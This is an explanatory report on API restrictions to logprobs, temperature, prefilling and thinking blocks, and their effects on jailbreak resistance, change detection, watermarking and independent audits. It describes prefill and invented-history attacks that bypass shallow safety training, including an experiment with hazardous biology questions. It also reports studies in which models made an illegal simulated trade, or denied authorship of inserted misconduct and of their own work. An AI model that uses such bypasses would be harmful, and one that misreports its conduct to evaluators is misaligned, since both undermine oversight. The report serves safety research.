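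Asking a model how confident it is may work less well than reading its token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate than the percentages that models stated, especially for smaller models.

Logprobs are a poorer guide to a model's uncertainty when it reasons before it answers. Once the model has settled on "approve" in its reasoning, that word may have a probability near 100%, yet another run might reach "reject" with equal confidence. Seeing this disagreement requires repeating the whole request, because the logprobs of a single final answer don't show it. Customers therefore lose less when a provider hides the logprobs of a reasoning model.

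### Detecting silent changes to a model

Customers also use logprobs to find out whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt every hour, ask for one token of output and compare the average logprobs over time. Averaging is necessary because rounding makes the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

In tests on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices above, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods that use only text. In more than four months of monitoring 189 API services, the researchers found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models that companies hosted for customers. Two providers the researchers contacted declined to share details, and two others did not reply.

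Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs, so some of the same researchers developed a method that needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are tied for most likely. At temperature 0, repeated requests with such a prompt sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the requests return only one of them.

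At $2.20 a year, the text-only method rated a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one 90% of the time, close to the accuracy of the logprob method. Hiding logprobs thus made monitoring about 16 times more expensive, but still very cheap. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the text-only method flagged eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

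However, the method depends on low temperatures. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the logit of one by 0.04. At temperature 0, that token now appears every time. At temperature 1, the split moves only from 50–50 to 51–49, and it takes about 10,000 draws to distinguish that shift from chance. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the model's first token.

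A provider that hides logprobs and fixes the temperature at 1 therefore blocks both cheap ways of detecting a change to the model. The $146 method works at temperature 1, but it ranked the changed model higher only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

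## Prefilling and edits to the model's side of the conversation

Temperature changes the odds of each token the model samples, while a customer who prefills the start of an answer chooses those tokens directly. The providers have not cited safety when explaining why they fix the temperature. However, an OpenAI employee has given safety as the reason for restricting prefilling, and Anthropic has named misuse of prefilling as a problem.

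### How a supplied opening changes the odds

Models usually refuse in their first few words. Every possible answer to a harmful request opens either with a refusal or in some other way, so the harm rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(refusal opening) × P(harm | refusal opening) + P(other opening) × P(harm | other opening)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and never gives a harmful answer after doing so. After any other opening, it gives one 60% of the time. The harm rate is then 1% of 60%, or 0.6%. If a customer supplies an opening that isn't a refusal, the harm rate rises to 60%. The model itself hasn't changed. It was already this likely to give a harmful answer after such an opening, but it rarely produced one.

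Lowering the temperature doesn't help. It makes the refusal opening more certain for everyone else, but the customer who prefills never reaches that draw.

The model can still change course and refuse later in the answer. How often it does so depends on its training.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how answers begin, which they call shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but doesn't change the probability of each later token given the ones before it. The model then never produces the answer on its own, but if someone supplies the first token, the rest is as likely as it was before training.

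Their first evidence is that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. One of Google's Gemma models used a single phrase in 96.7% of cases.

They then tried refusal openings on the base versions of such models, which have had no safety training. Without a refusal opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With one, the rates fell to 2–16% for Llama and 1–14% for Gemma, depending on the wording. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its answers with a refusal.

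To test whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to the safety-trained and base versions and compared their predictions at every token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones, so the two versions predicted similar continuations once a harmful answer had begun.

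Standard training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself, and if nearly all of those open with a refusal, training almost never penalises what the model would write after a different opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a similar explanation, that models learn safety incompletely at later token positions.

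### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy: training the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful.

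The table gives the share of harmful requests for which Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output, before and after this extra training.

| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the damage in the "before" column comes from the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection is concentrated there. Retraining made the model only slightly worse for ordinary use. Its win rate against an older model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

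The training also helped against attacks that vary the temperature, top-p and top-k until the model gives a harmful answer, cutting their success rate on the same benchmark from 54.9% to 11.3%. If the model can recover from an unlikely first token, that token is less likely to lead to a harmful answer, whether a customer supplied it or the decoder sampled it.

The longest prefill in the test was 40 tokens, well within the range the model had trained on, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle much longer prefills. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

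Later results are more mixed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a training method meant to defend against attacks through the prompt also works against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The attacks' average success rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it stayed above 83% for Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that some models may need training on prefills specifically.

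*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training, and the models also withstood prefilling better. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) used prefilling as a harder test because ordinary safety tests had become too easy to distinguish between training methods. Standard fine-tuning still produced the shallow pattern, and an alternative method reduced it for most of the base models tested.

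A reasoning model's answer can also go wrong during the thinking, because someone who controls how the thinking starts can steer everything that follows. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore gave half of its training examples a misleading start to the thinking, which leaned towards complying with harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. Including the harmless requests should keep the model from learning to refuse whenever its thinking looks odd. The same procedure generated the prefills for training and testing, so the results may overstate how well the model copes with unfamiliar prefills.

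A model's internal state may also indicate that an answer is harmful even when the model keeps writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into half-written answers and read the model's internal state at those points. This state clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and more so as the answers grew longer. The internal state at ordinary tokens in the same answers distinguished them much less clearly. A provider could run this check on its own servers partway through an answer, regardless of who wrote the beginning.

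None of this has solved the problem for models that anyone can download. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found the same weakness in the latest of these models.

### The same start for every copy

Most customers who prefill mean no harm. A company might begin all its assistant's answers with the same words, perhaps to sound confident or to get a particular format. Every copy of the assistant then starts its answers identically, even at a temperature of 1.

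Suppose that 1% of the situations an assistant meets are misleading. Left to itself, it opens cautiously in 90% of them and confidently in the other 10%. After a cautious opening, the answer is harmful 1% of the time, and after a confident one 80% of the time. In ordinary situations, the harm rate is 0.1% whatever the opening. The correlation formula then gives these results:

| Opening | Harm rate, misleading | Mean harm rate | Two copies both fail | Correlation |
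|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model draws its own | 8.9% | 0.19% | 0.008% | 0.04 |
| Company supplies the confident one | 80% | 0.90% | 0.64% | 0.71 |
| Company supplies the cautious one | 1% | 0.11% | 0.0002% | 0.001 |

The confident opening raises the mean harm rate about fivefold and makes joint failures 80 times as common. If 1,000 copies meet the same misleading situation, about 89 fail when each draws its own opening, and about 800 fail when they all start with the confident one. Most of the copies that would have started cautiously, and could have contradicted the others, now make the same mistake.

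Prefilling can also make copies safer, as the last row shows. Qi and colleagues made base models safer by prefilling their responses with the openings of refusals. A company that loses prefilling can no longer use it for this purpose.

Even a neutral prefill, such as an opening bracket, could make a model less safe because it takes up the place where a refusal would normally begin. If safety training is shallow, a company that only wants tidy data could unknowingly make every copy of the model more likely to give harmful answers. The effect is probably much smaller than in the experiments, which supplied openings from harmful answers, because a bracket does little to push the model toward such answers.

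### The argument over disabling prefilling

Around the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had opposite policies on prefilling. People from both companies discussed them on the forum LessWrong in the thread *evhub's Shortform*, where Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had asked what his company should do differently.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested disabling prefilling. He called prefilling a known way around safety training that, to his knowledge, no model resisted perfectly. He wrote that OpenAI had disabled it for safety, even though customers loved the extra control. He hoped that all the major providers would do the same, and thought that the longer some kept offering prefilling, the more likely the rest were to give up and offer less safe configurations too. He was open to the objection that prefilling adds little to what other attacks can already do.

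One participant replied that the gain in robustness didn't justify removing prefilling, and that AI companies should prioritize resistance to such attacks only as practice for future problems. The participant said removing prefilling would reduce direct harm now, but expected it to increase long-term risk because such work competes with work on existential risks. The participant accepted that robustness would matter more once models could give more help with biological weapons.

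Abhinav Pola agreed with Sanders and ran a small experiment on Claude Sonnet 3.5 with questions about hazardous biology. The model declined to answer only 1.5% of the time when the API presented a long invented history as the model's own earlier turns, but it declined every time when a similar history appeared as plain text. The model apparently gave much more weight to words that the API labelled as its own.

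But Pola's experiment used complete earlier answers, whereas Sanders's proposal concerned the unfinished answer that the model has to continue. Sanders noted in the same thread that OpenAI also let customers invent complete answers, so his proposal would have left Pola's method available. Pola's experiment therefore supports the objection that attackers have good alternatives at least as much as it supports a ban.

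A participant writing for Anthropic said the company still allowed prefilling partly because it believed that its Constitutional Classifiers withstood the technique. These classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (3 February 2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a way around it that would work across many requests, but that it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% and did about as well on artificial tests.

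Anthropic's answer has a sound argument behind it. An output classifier receives the same text whether the model or the customer wrote the beginning, so a prefill that gets past the model's training doesn't automatically get past the classifier. But this protects only against the harms the classifier screens for, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Pola also objected that Anthropic's public challenge seemed to allow only one prefilled turn, while real attackers typically use hundreds. Anthropic researchers later found a related weakness in the earlier classifiers, which evaluated outputs in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced classifiers that evaluate each answer in the context of the whole conversation. The paper also concedes that no defence is perfectly robust.

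### Anthropic's reversal

About a year after the exchange, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without prefilling, as Sanders had asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's testing, describes prefilling as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

Anthropic gives no figure for the amount of misuse. It presents the removal as part of an API change, so misuse may not have been the only motive. It doesn't say there that the classifiers had failed. Both of its positions could have been right if the classifiers stopped the most dangerous answers but prefilling still produced other kinds of harmful answers.

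The system card helps settle the disagreement on LessWrong. In it, Anthropic calls prefilling an unfinished answer a more powerful technique than inventing an earlier turn. If that is right, removing prefilling denies attackers a technique that their alternatives don't fully replace.

Blocking prefilling may be more useful for reasoning models, because a customer who supplies the start of the final answer could make the model skip its thinking. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when extended thinking was turned off.

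### What customers can still invent

Customers can still give Opus 4.6 a false history in which it appears to have cooperated with misuse. Anthropic says the model remains vulnerable to this, though less so than other models and slightly less so than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

Unlike a prefill, an invented history leaves the model to generate the opening of its next answer and only changes the odds of each opening. Suppose it lowers the chance of a refusal opening in the first example from 99% to 80%. The harm rate is then 20% of 60%, or 12%, which is 20 times the original rate but a fifth of the rate with a prefill.

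Providers would find it hard to forbid false histories, because the customer's program normally resends the whole conversation with every request. Customers also have legitimate reasons to edit the conversation, such as shortening a long exchange or adding a reminder. Since November 2026, Anthropic has offered a trial feature that keeps conversations on its own servers, meant to make long exchanges faster.

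A model could also learn to detect inserted or edited turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, studies whether models can distinguish such turns from their own. This ability would help against misuse, but it could undermine the many safety tests that also rely on inserting or editing turns.

### Forced tool calls

In September 2026, Anthropic restricted another way of dictating how an answer begins. Developers could previously force Claude to respond by calling a particular tool, such as a web search, or any tool on a list. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error for such requests.

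A forced tool call is like a prefill in that it constrains how the output begins. The model has to start with a call, so it can't open with a refusal in ordinary words, although it still writes the call's contents. Under the new rule, the model decides whether to call a tool, and an option called strict tool use makes any call follow the developer's specified format. A program that needs a call every time now has to handle the case where the model answers in prose.

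Anthropic announced this change in its release notes without giving a reason. It may have nothing to do with misuse. For example, Opus 5.5 always thinks before it answers, and a rule that output must begin with a tool call might not work well with that.

### Checks on the model's earlier thinking

Anthropic's stated reason for its checks on conversation history is mainly about copying. When a recent Claude model thinks, the API returns the thinking as an encrypted block. The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

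Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its thinking by making the right edits to the conversation before an encrypted thinking block. Competitors could then use the thinking for distillation, which Anthropic says often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts.

The API now compares the instructions, tools and messages before each block with those that originally produced it. If anything differs, the request fails. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, and the model then answers without its earlier thinking. Anthropic advises against relying on this for long because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

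| Model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No check | Check applies |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse of this kind there.

On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a block can also be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. If another account sends the block, the API removes it and still answers the request. This protects private information in transcripts that people share or leak, and stops copiers from moving their collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

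Under the other rule, the API removes Fable 5.2's thinking when a conversation moves to any other model except Mythos 5.2. The API can keep thinking from several other models when a conversation moves to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says it restricts transfers from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

These rules do little against the false histories described above. As Anthropic describes it, the check compares a thinking block with the conversation, so it cannot be applied to a history that someone invented from scratch and sent without one. Someone who edits a real conversation can also let the API remove the thinking blocks and then continue.

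The rules also don't change how often Claude's answers to ordinary requests are harmful, or how often copies of Claude fail together, because unedited conversations go through as before. Anthropic's safety argument is that another company's model trained on Claude's thinking could gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. How much harm the rules prevent depends on how much those companies need the thinking and what the models trained on it would do.

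Honest developers' programs that summarise old messages, insert reminders or swap tools during a conversation may stop working. Anthropic offers its own features for summarising messages and swapping tools without breaking the match.

### What structured outputs replace

An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, advised developers to prefill responses to skip introductions, get data in formats such as JSON and keep the model in character during role-play. Programs that relied on prefilling needed a substitute when Opus 4.6 arrived. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there was no transition period and reported that Anthropic's migration guide recommended structured outputs or rewritten prompts.

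With structured outputs, the developer specifies the required format, such as a record with one field, "decision", that must contain either "approve" or "reject". This is usually done with constrained decoding. At each step, the decoder removes every token that would break the format, rescales the probabilities of the rest and samples from them. Top-k and top-p instead remove tokens based on their probability.

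If the model would begin with the required bracket only 30% of the time and with a friendly sentence otherwise, the filter blocks the sentence and the bracket appears every time. Structured outputs enforce a format at least as well as a prefill, which fixes only the beginning, after which the model can still break the format.

They also give the customer less influence over the content, because the model still chooses what to put in each field. But a strict format can also leave no room for a refusal. In the example, the model has to approve or reject even if it should do neither. A careful developer would add an option to decline, so that copies of the model facing a bad request aren't all forced to give one of two wrong answers.

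Structured outputs don't replace the other uses of prefilling. A developer who wants the model to keep a character's voice or skip an introduction has to ask for that in the instructions. ProAndMax wrote a small program that automatically turns each prefill into an instruction about how to begin the answer. The model writes the opening itself and may ignore the instruction. An instruction is therefore less reliable than a prefill for an honest developer, but it gives the model a chance to refuse.

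O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* argues that some of the unreliability people blame on models arises because providers withhold prefilling, constrained decoding and logprobs. Structured outputs let developers enforce a format, but they don't let them supply half a paragraph for the model to continue. On the newer Claude models, developers can only ask for this in the prompt.

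## Effects on testing, watermarking and outside audits

A provider that fixes the decoding settings can run its safety tests with the same settings its customers get. Fixed settings also help it watermark everything the model writes. But outside developers and evaluators lose controls they could use to catch errors and find rare failures.

### Testing the settings that customers get

A measured harm rate applies only to the settings used in the test, so a model with adjustable settings is in effect many systems. If customers can set the temperature from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0.1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1, there are 210 combinations. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes 3 million answers, so testing every combination separately would take 630 million.

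Testers wouldn't need to try every decoding setting, because neighbouring settings give similar results, but they would need to test more than the extremes. For example, when Beyer and colleagues sent repeated requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the requests succeeded most often near a temperature of 1.

Testing a model at different decoding settings from those customers use can be badly misleading. In Libert and colleagues' simulated trading job, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade about ten times as often at a temperature of 0.6 as at 0. A provider that tested only at 0 would have missed most of the harm to customers who used 0.6.

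A fixed temperature prevents a mismatch between testing and customer use only if the provider also tests at that temperature. Customers still choose the instructions, the tools and often the reasoning effort, and each of these can change the harm rate. A customer who draws 11 answers and takes the most common one is using a system the provider may never have tested.

### How a watermark depends on the draw

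A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in the decoder's choice of tokens. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would add one to text from its new models to comply with European Union rules on marking AI-generated content. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic says it can't reliably limit the change to Europe, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind.

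SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the decoder uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking label of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one labelled 1. If both have the same label, it picks one at random.

Anyone with the key can work out the labels again and count the 1s. In ordinary text, about half the tokens have a 1. In watermarked text the share is higher, by an amount that depends on the probabilities at each step:

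share of 1s = 1/2 + 1/4 × ( 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) )

The sum of the squared token probabilities is the chance that both candidates are the same token. When they are, the decoder has no choice to make, and the token is labelled 1 half the time. When the candidates differ, at least one is labelled 1 three-quarters of the time. The watermark therefore needs steps where several tokens are plausible.

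The table covers the case where every step is a choice between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. The last column gives the length at which the expected count of 1s is four standard errors above the count expected in ordinary text.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Share of 1s | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0 | 50% | No watermark |
| 0.5 | 94% and 6% | 52.8% | 5,200 |
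| 1 | 80% and 20% | 58% | 625 |
| 2 | 67% and 33% | 61% | 324 |

Halving the temperature means that detecting the watermark takes about eight times as much text, and greedy decoding removes the watermark entirely. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.7 would also remove it, because the model could choose only the more likely word.

This matches the limits Anthropic acknowledges. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works, Flags Its Limitations* reports that the watermark may not be detectable in very short or narrowly factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

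On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries the watermark, but might not carry it if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. A later version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for six older models: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. It also lists Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, which reject non-default settings, without the warning.

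The release note doesn't give a reason for the warning, but the warning is consistent with the simplified scheme. Anthropic's API has a default temperature of 1, which is also the maximum, so any change from the default lowers the temperature and weakens the watermark. A stricter top-p or top-k can also weaken it by removing alternative tokens.

Fixed settings make the watermark more dependable, but this doesn't show Anthropic fixed them for that purpose. It began rejecting other values with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about four months before it announced the watermark, and its release notes don't connect the two.

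Prefilling and logprobs would also leave some text without a watermark. Prefilled words can't carry one because the decoder doesn't choose them. A customer with enough access to logprobs could sample tokens without the provider's decoder, and the resulting text would have no watermark.

Averaged over all possible keys, the simplified scheme leaves every token's probability unchanged, so the watermark shouldn't raise or lower the harm rate. However, it could make copies slightly more alike, because copies with the same key and preceding tokens also share the labels. If a harmful option has a probability of 60%, two independent copies both choose it 36% of the time. Shared labels raise this to 39%, and further rounds of the tournament would increase it more. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark uses only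 "low-stakes" word choices. If so, the effect on harmful decisions should be small.

### The case that withholding controls is a safety cost

*Don't Blame the Model*, which O'Reilly republished from the Substack newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues that developers need these controls to build reliable applications. It treats a provider's neglect of reliability as a safety problem in its own right, because people increasingly use models in medicine and law, where a wrong answer can do serious damage.

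Developers can use logprobs to identify close decisions and send them to a person for review, and prefilling to keep the good part of an answer and regenerate the rest. Suppose a report has ten paragraphs, each with a 90% chance of being right. All ten will be right in only 35% of drafts, so a developer who starts again after each faulty draft will generate about 29 paragraphs on average, compared with about 11 for one who checks each paragraph and regenerates only the faulty ones. Without prefilling, the developer has to ask the model to continue from the accepted text, and the model may rewrite that text or add a new introduction.

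Constrained decoding lets a developer rule out unacceptable answers before the model writes them. Most APIs offer this only for JSON. The article calls for providers to support other formats and rules, such as allowing only legal chess moves. JSON already covers some important cases, such as restricting a field to the doses a hospital stocks.

The article acknowledges the providers' reasons for these restrictions. A competitor can learn less from each answer without logprobs, which slows distillation. Companies reportedly hide the full reasoning to slow distillation too, and also to let the model reason without censoring itself. Prefilling helps people get around safety training, and Ted Sanders says OpenAI disabled it for that reason. The article argues that companies already screen prompts with separate classifiers and could screen prefills the same way.

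That reply is weaker than the article's case for logprobs, because classifiers stop only the kinds of harm they screen for. Hiding logprobs seems to offer less protection, since Nie and colleagues found that written solutions alone can transfer most of a skill. It also takes away a cheap and useful check from customers who sort claims or documents with a model that doesn't reason.

For reasoning models, the logprobs of the final answer are less informative, so the article recommends providing logprobs for the reasoning as well. These would show where the reasoning could have gone another way, but they would also give competitors some of the most valuable material for distillation.

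The article doesn't measure how many harmful errors these controls would prevent, so the size of the loss in safety is unknown. It also overstates one restriction by saying that OpenAI no longer provides logprobs for GPT-5 models, although several later models in that family return them when reasoning is off.

As a compromise, the article proposes a separate, more advanced API, which providers could limit to customers they have vetted. The article reports that OpenAI already requires a government ID before showing summaries of a model's reasoning.

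### What evaluators use the controls for

Testers can raise the temperature to make rare failures more common. If the first token decides whether a model refuses, a failure with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 has a probability of 3.1% at temperature 2. Testers then need about 96 answers, instead of about 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Testing at a higher temperature doesn't measure how often customers would see these failures, because testers can't use the odds formula to convert the rate for a complete answer back to temperature 1. High temperatures also produce incoherent text, which testers have to separate from real failures.

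Besides helping to estimate rare behaviour, logprobs can make ordinary tests more precise. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model's chance of answering correctly averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between questions. If evaluators sample one answer per question, the standard error of the score is about 2.0 points. If they read the probability of the correct answer directly, they remove the randomness of sampling, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. With one sampled answer per question, they would need nearly 1,170 questions to get the same precision. Reading probabilities works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

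Prefilling lets evaluators test a model in situations it rarely reaches on its own. If a model starts to misbehave in 1% of runs, evaluators need about 5,000 runs to get 50 in which they can see what it does next. They need only 50 runs if they write the start of the misbehavior themselves, as a prefill or an invented history.

### Whether models notice the prefill

Tests that prefill the start of a model's response rely on the model treating the supplied text as its own. Wang and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this assumption with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options into the model's thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

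When the inserted text opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the researchers put it. The model never identified its own text as foreign. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the insertions in its thinking.

Models also often returned to their usual preference without reporting a problem. In 32% to 40% of its trials, Opus 4.5 either reported a problem or returned to its usual preference, but not both. An evaluator therefore can't rule out that the prefill affected the test just because the model doesn't mention it.

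The researchers also looked at safety tests in which a model receives a history of its own supposed misconduct and can continue it. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted turns in 88% of cases.

Tests that insert misconduct into a model's output could make the model look safer than it is if it behaves better when it notices the insertion. Suppose a model would continue its own misconduct 10% of the time but never continues misconduct it recognises as someone else's. If it recognises 88% of the insertions, the test will measure a rate of 1.2%, about an eighth of the true rate.

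The 88% figure may overstate the problem. In a separate experiment with replaced turns, models almost never raised the subject unprompted. The misconduct test also had no comparable history that the model had really written. Models may also deny authorship for reasons other than recognition. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 even denied having done most of its own successful work. Some models seemed to rely on accidental clues, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added.

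Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure this awareness and control for it, but API restrictions make that harder. The preference experiment could include only models that accept prefilling, and eight remained after the researchers removed those with too few stable preferences. Where a closed model didn't allow prefilled thinking, the researchers imitated it with visible text, which isn't equivalent to the model's hidden reasoning.

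### Different levels of access for different users

The general problem predates the current restrictions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, while grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including its parameters and internal computations.

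"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box tests miss unusual failures because no one can try every input, and that the results depend heavily on which inputs the evaluators choose. A black-box tester also can't study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing a model without its output filter. Separating the model from its decoder is difficult for the same reason. If a hosted model with a fixed temperature gives one harmful answer, the tester has to repeat the request many times to tell whether it was the model's most likely answer or an unlucky draw.

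*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Fixed settings strengthen the second argument, because an outside tester then samples from the same distribution as every customer. But they don't help a tester who wants to know how the model would behave under other settings.

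One proposed answer is to give trusted evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including the ones below it.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, full reasoning, versions without safety training, and the ability to turn classifiers off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
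| 2 | Decoding settings, logprobs, fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | Large jumps in capability |
| 3 | Internal computations, full logits and full access to the classifiers | Releases that depend on the results of the evaluation |

Decoding settings and logprobs are in the middle level. Ordinary customers of the main hosted models could set the temperature until 2025, so this proposal would restore that control to selected evaluators. Charnock and colleagues don't list prefilling as an access method, although evaluators use it often.

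The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what this involves. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the second level now, and note that companies have previously provided sampling controls, logprobs and fine-tuning. They acknowledge that logprobs can reveal details such as a model's hidden size, but consider contracts and controlled interfaces enough to manage the risk.

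Access also has to last long enough to be useful. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Programmes for independent researchers can partly make up for these restrictions. For example, Anthropic still provides access to certain retired models, which may let researchers study models that still accept a temperature setting. This doesn't help them test the newest models.

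### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work on company equipment and can use internal tools.

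Employee-level access would presumably let METR choose decoding settings and read logprobs, since people who can run a model internally aren't bound by the public API's rules. But outside readers may see little of the resulting evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

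OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list of resources, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention logprobs, prefilling or decoding settings. METR may sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the quoted terms don't specify whether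 it can choose the temperature.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out more detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their full reasoning and run some of their own tests. The terms don't mention logprobs, prefilling or decoding settings either. The tools OpenAI provides could still include some of these controls, and Transluce can ask for more access. It has promised to publish what it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how this affected its conclusions.

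Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have. A standard could name these controls, as Charnock and colleagues do for decoding settings and logprobs. But it would help only the few organisations that companies admit. University researchers and customers testing a hosted model would still be limited to the settings its public API allows.

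## Open-weight models, where users choose every setting

None of the restrictions on hosted models applies to users who download a model's weights and run the decoder themselves. The developer can still influence these users through the default settings it publishes and how it trained the model, but they can change the settings and train the weights further.

### A settings file that anyone can edit

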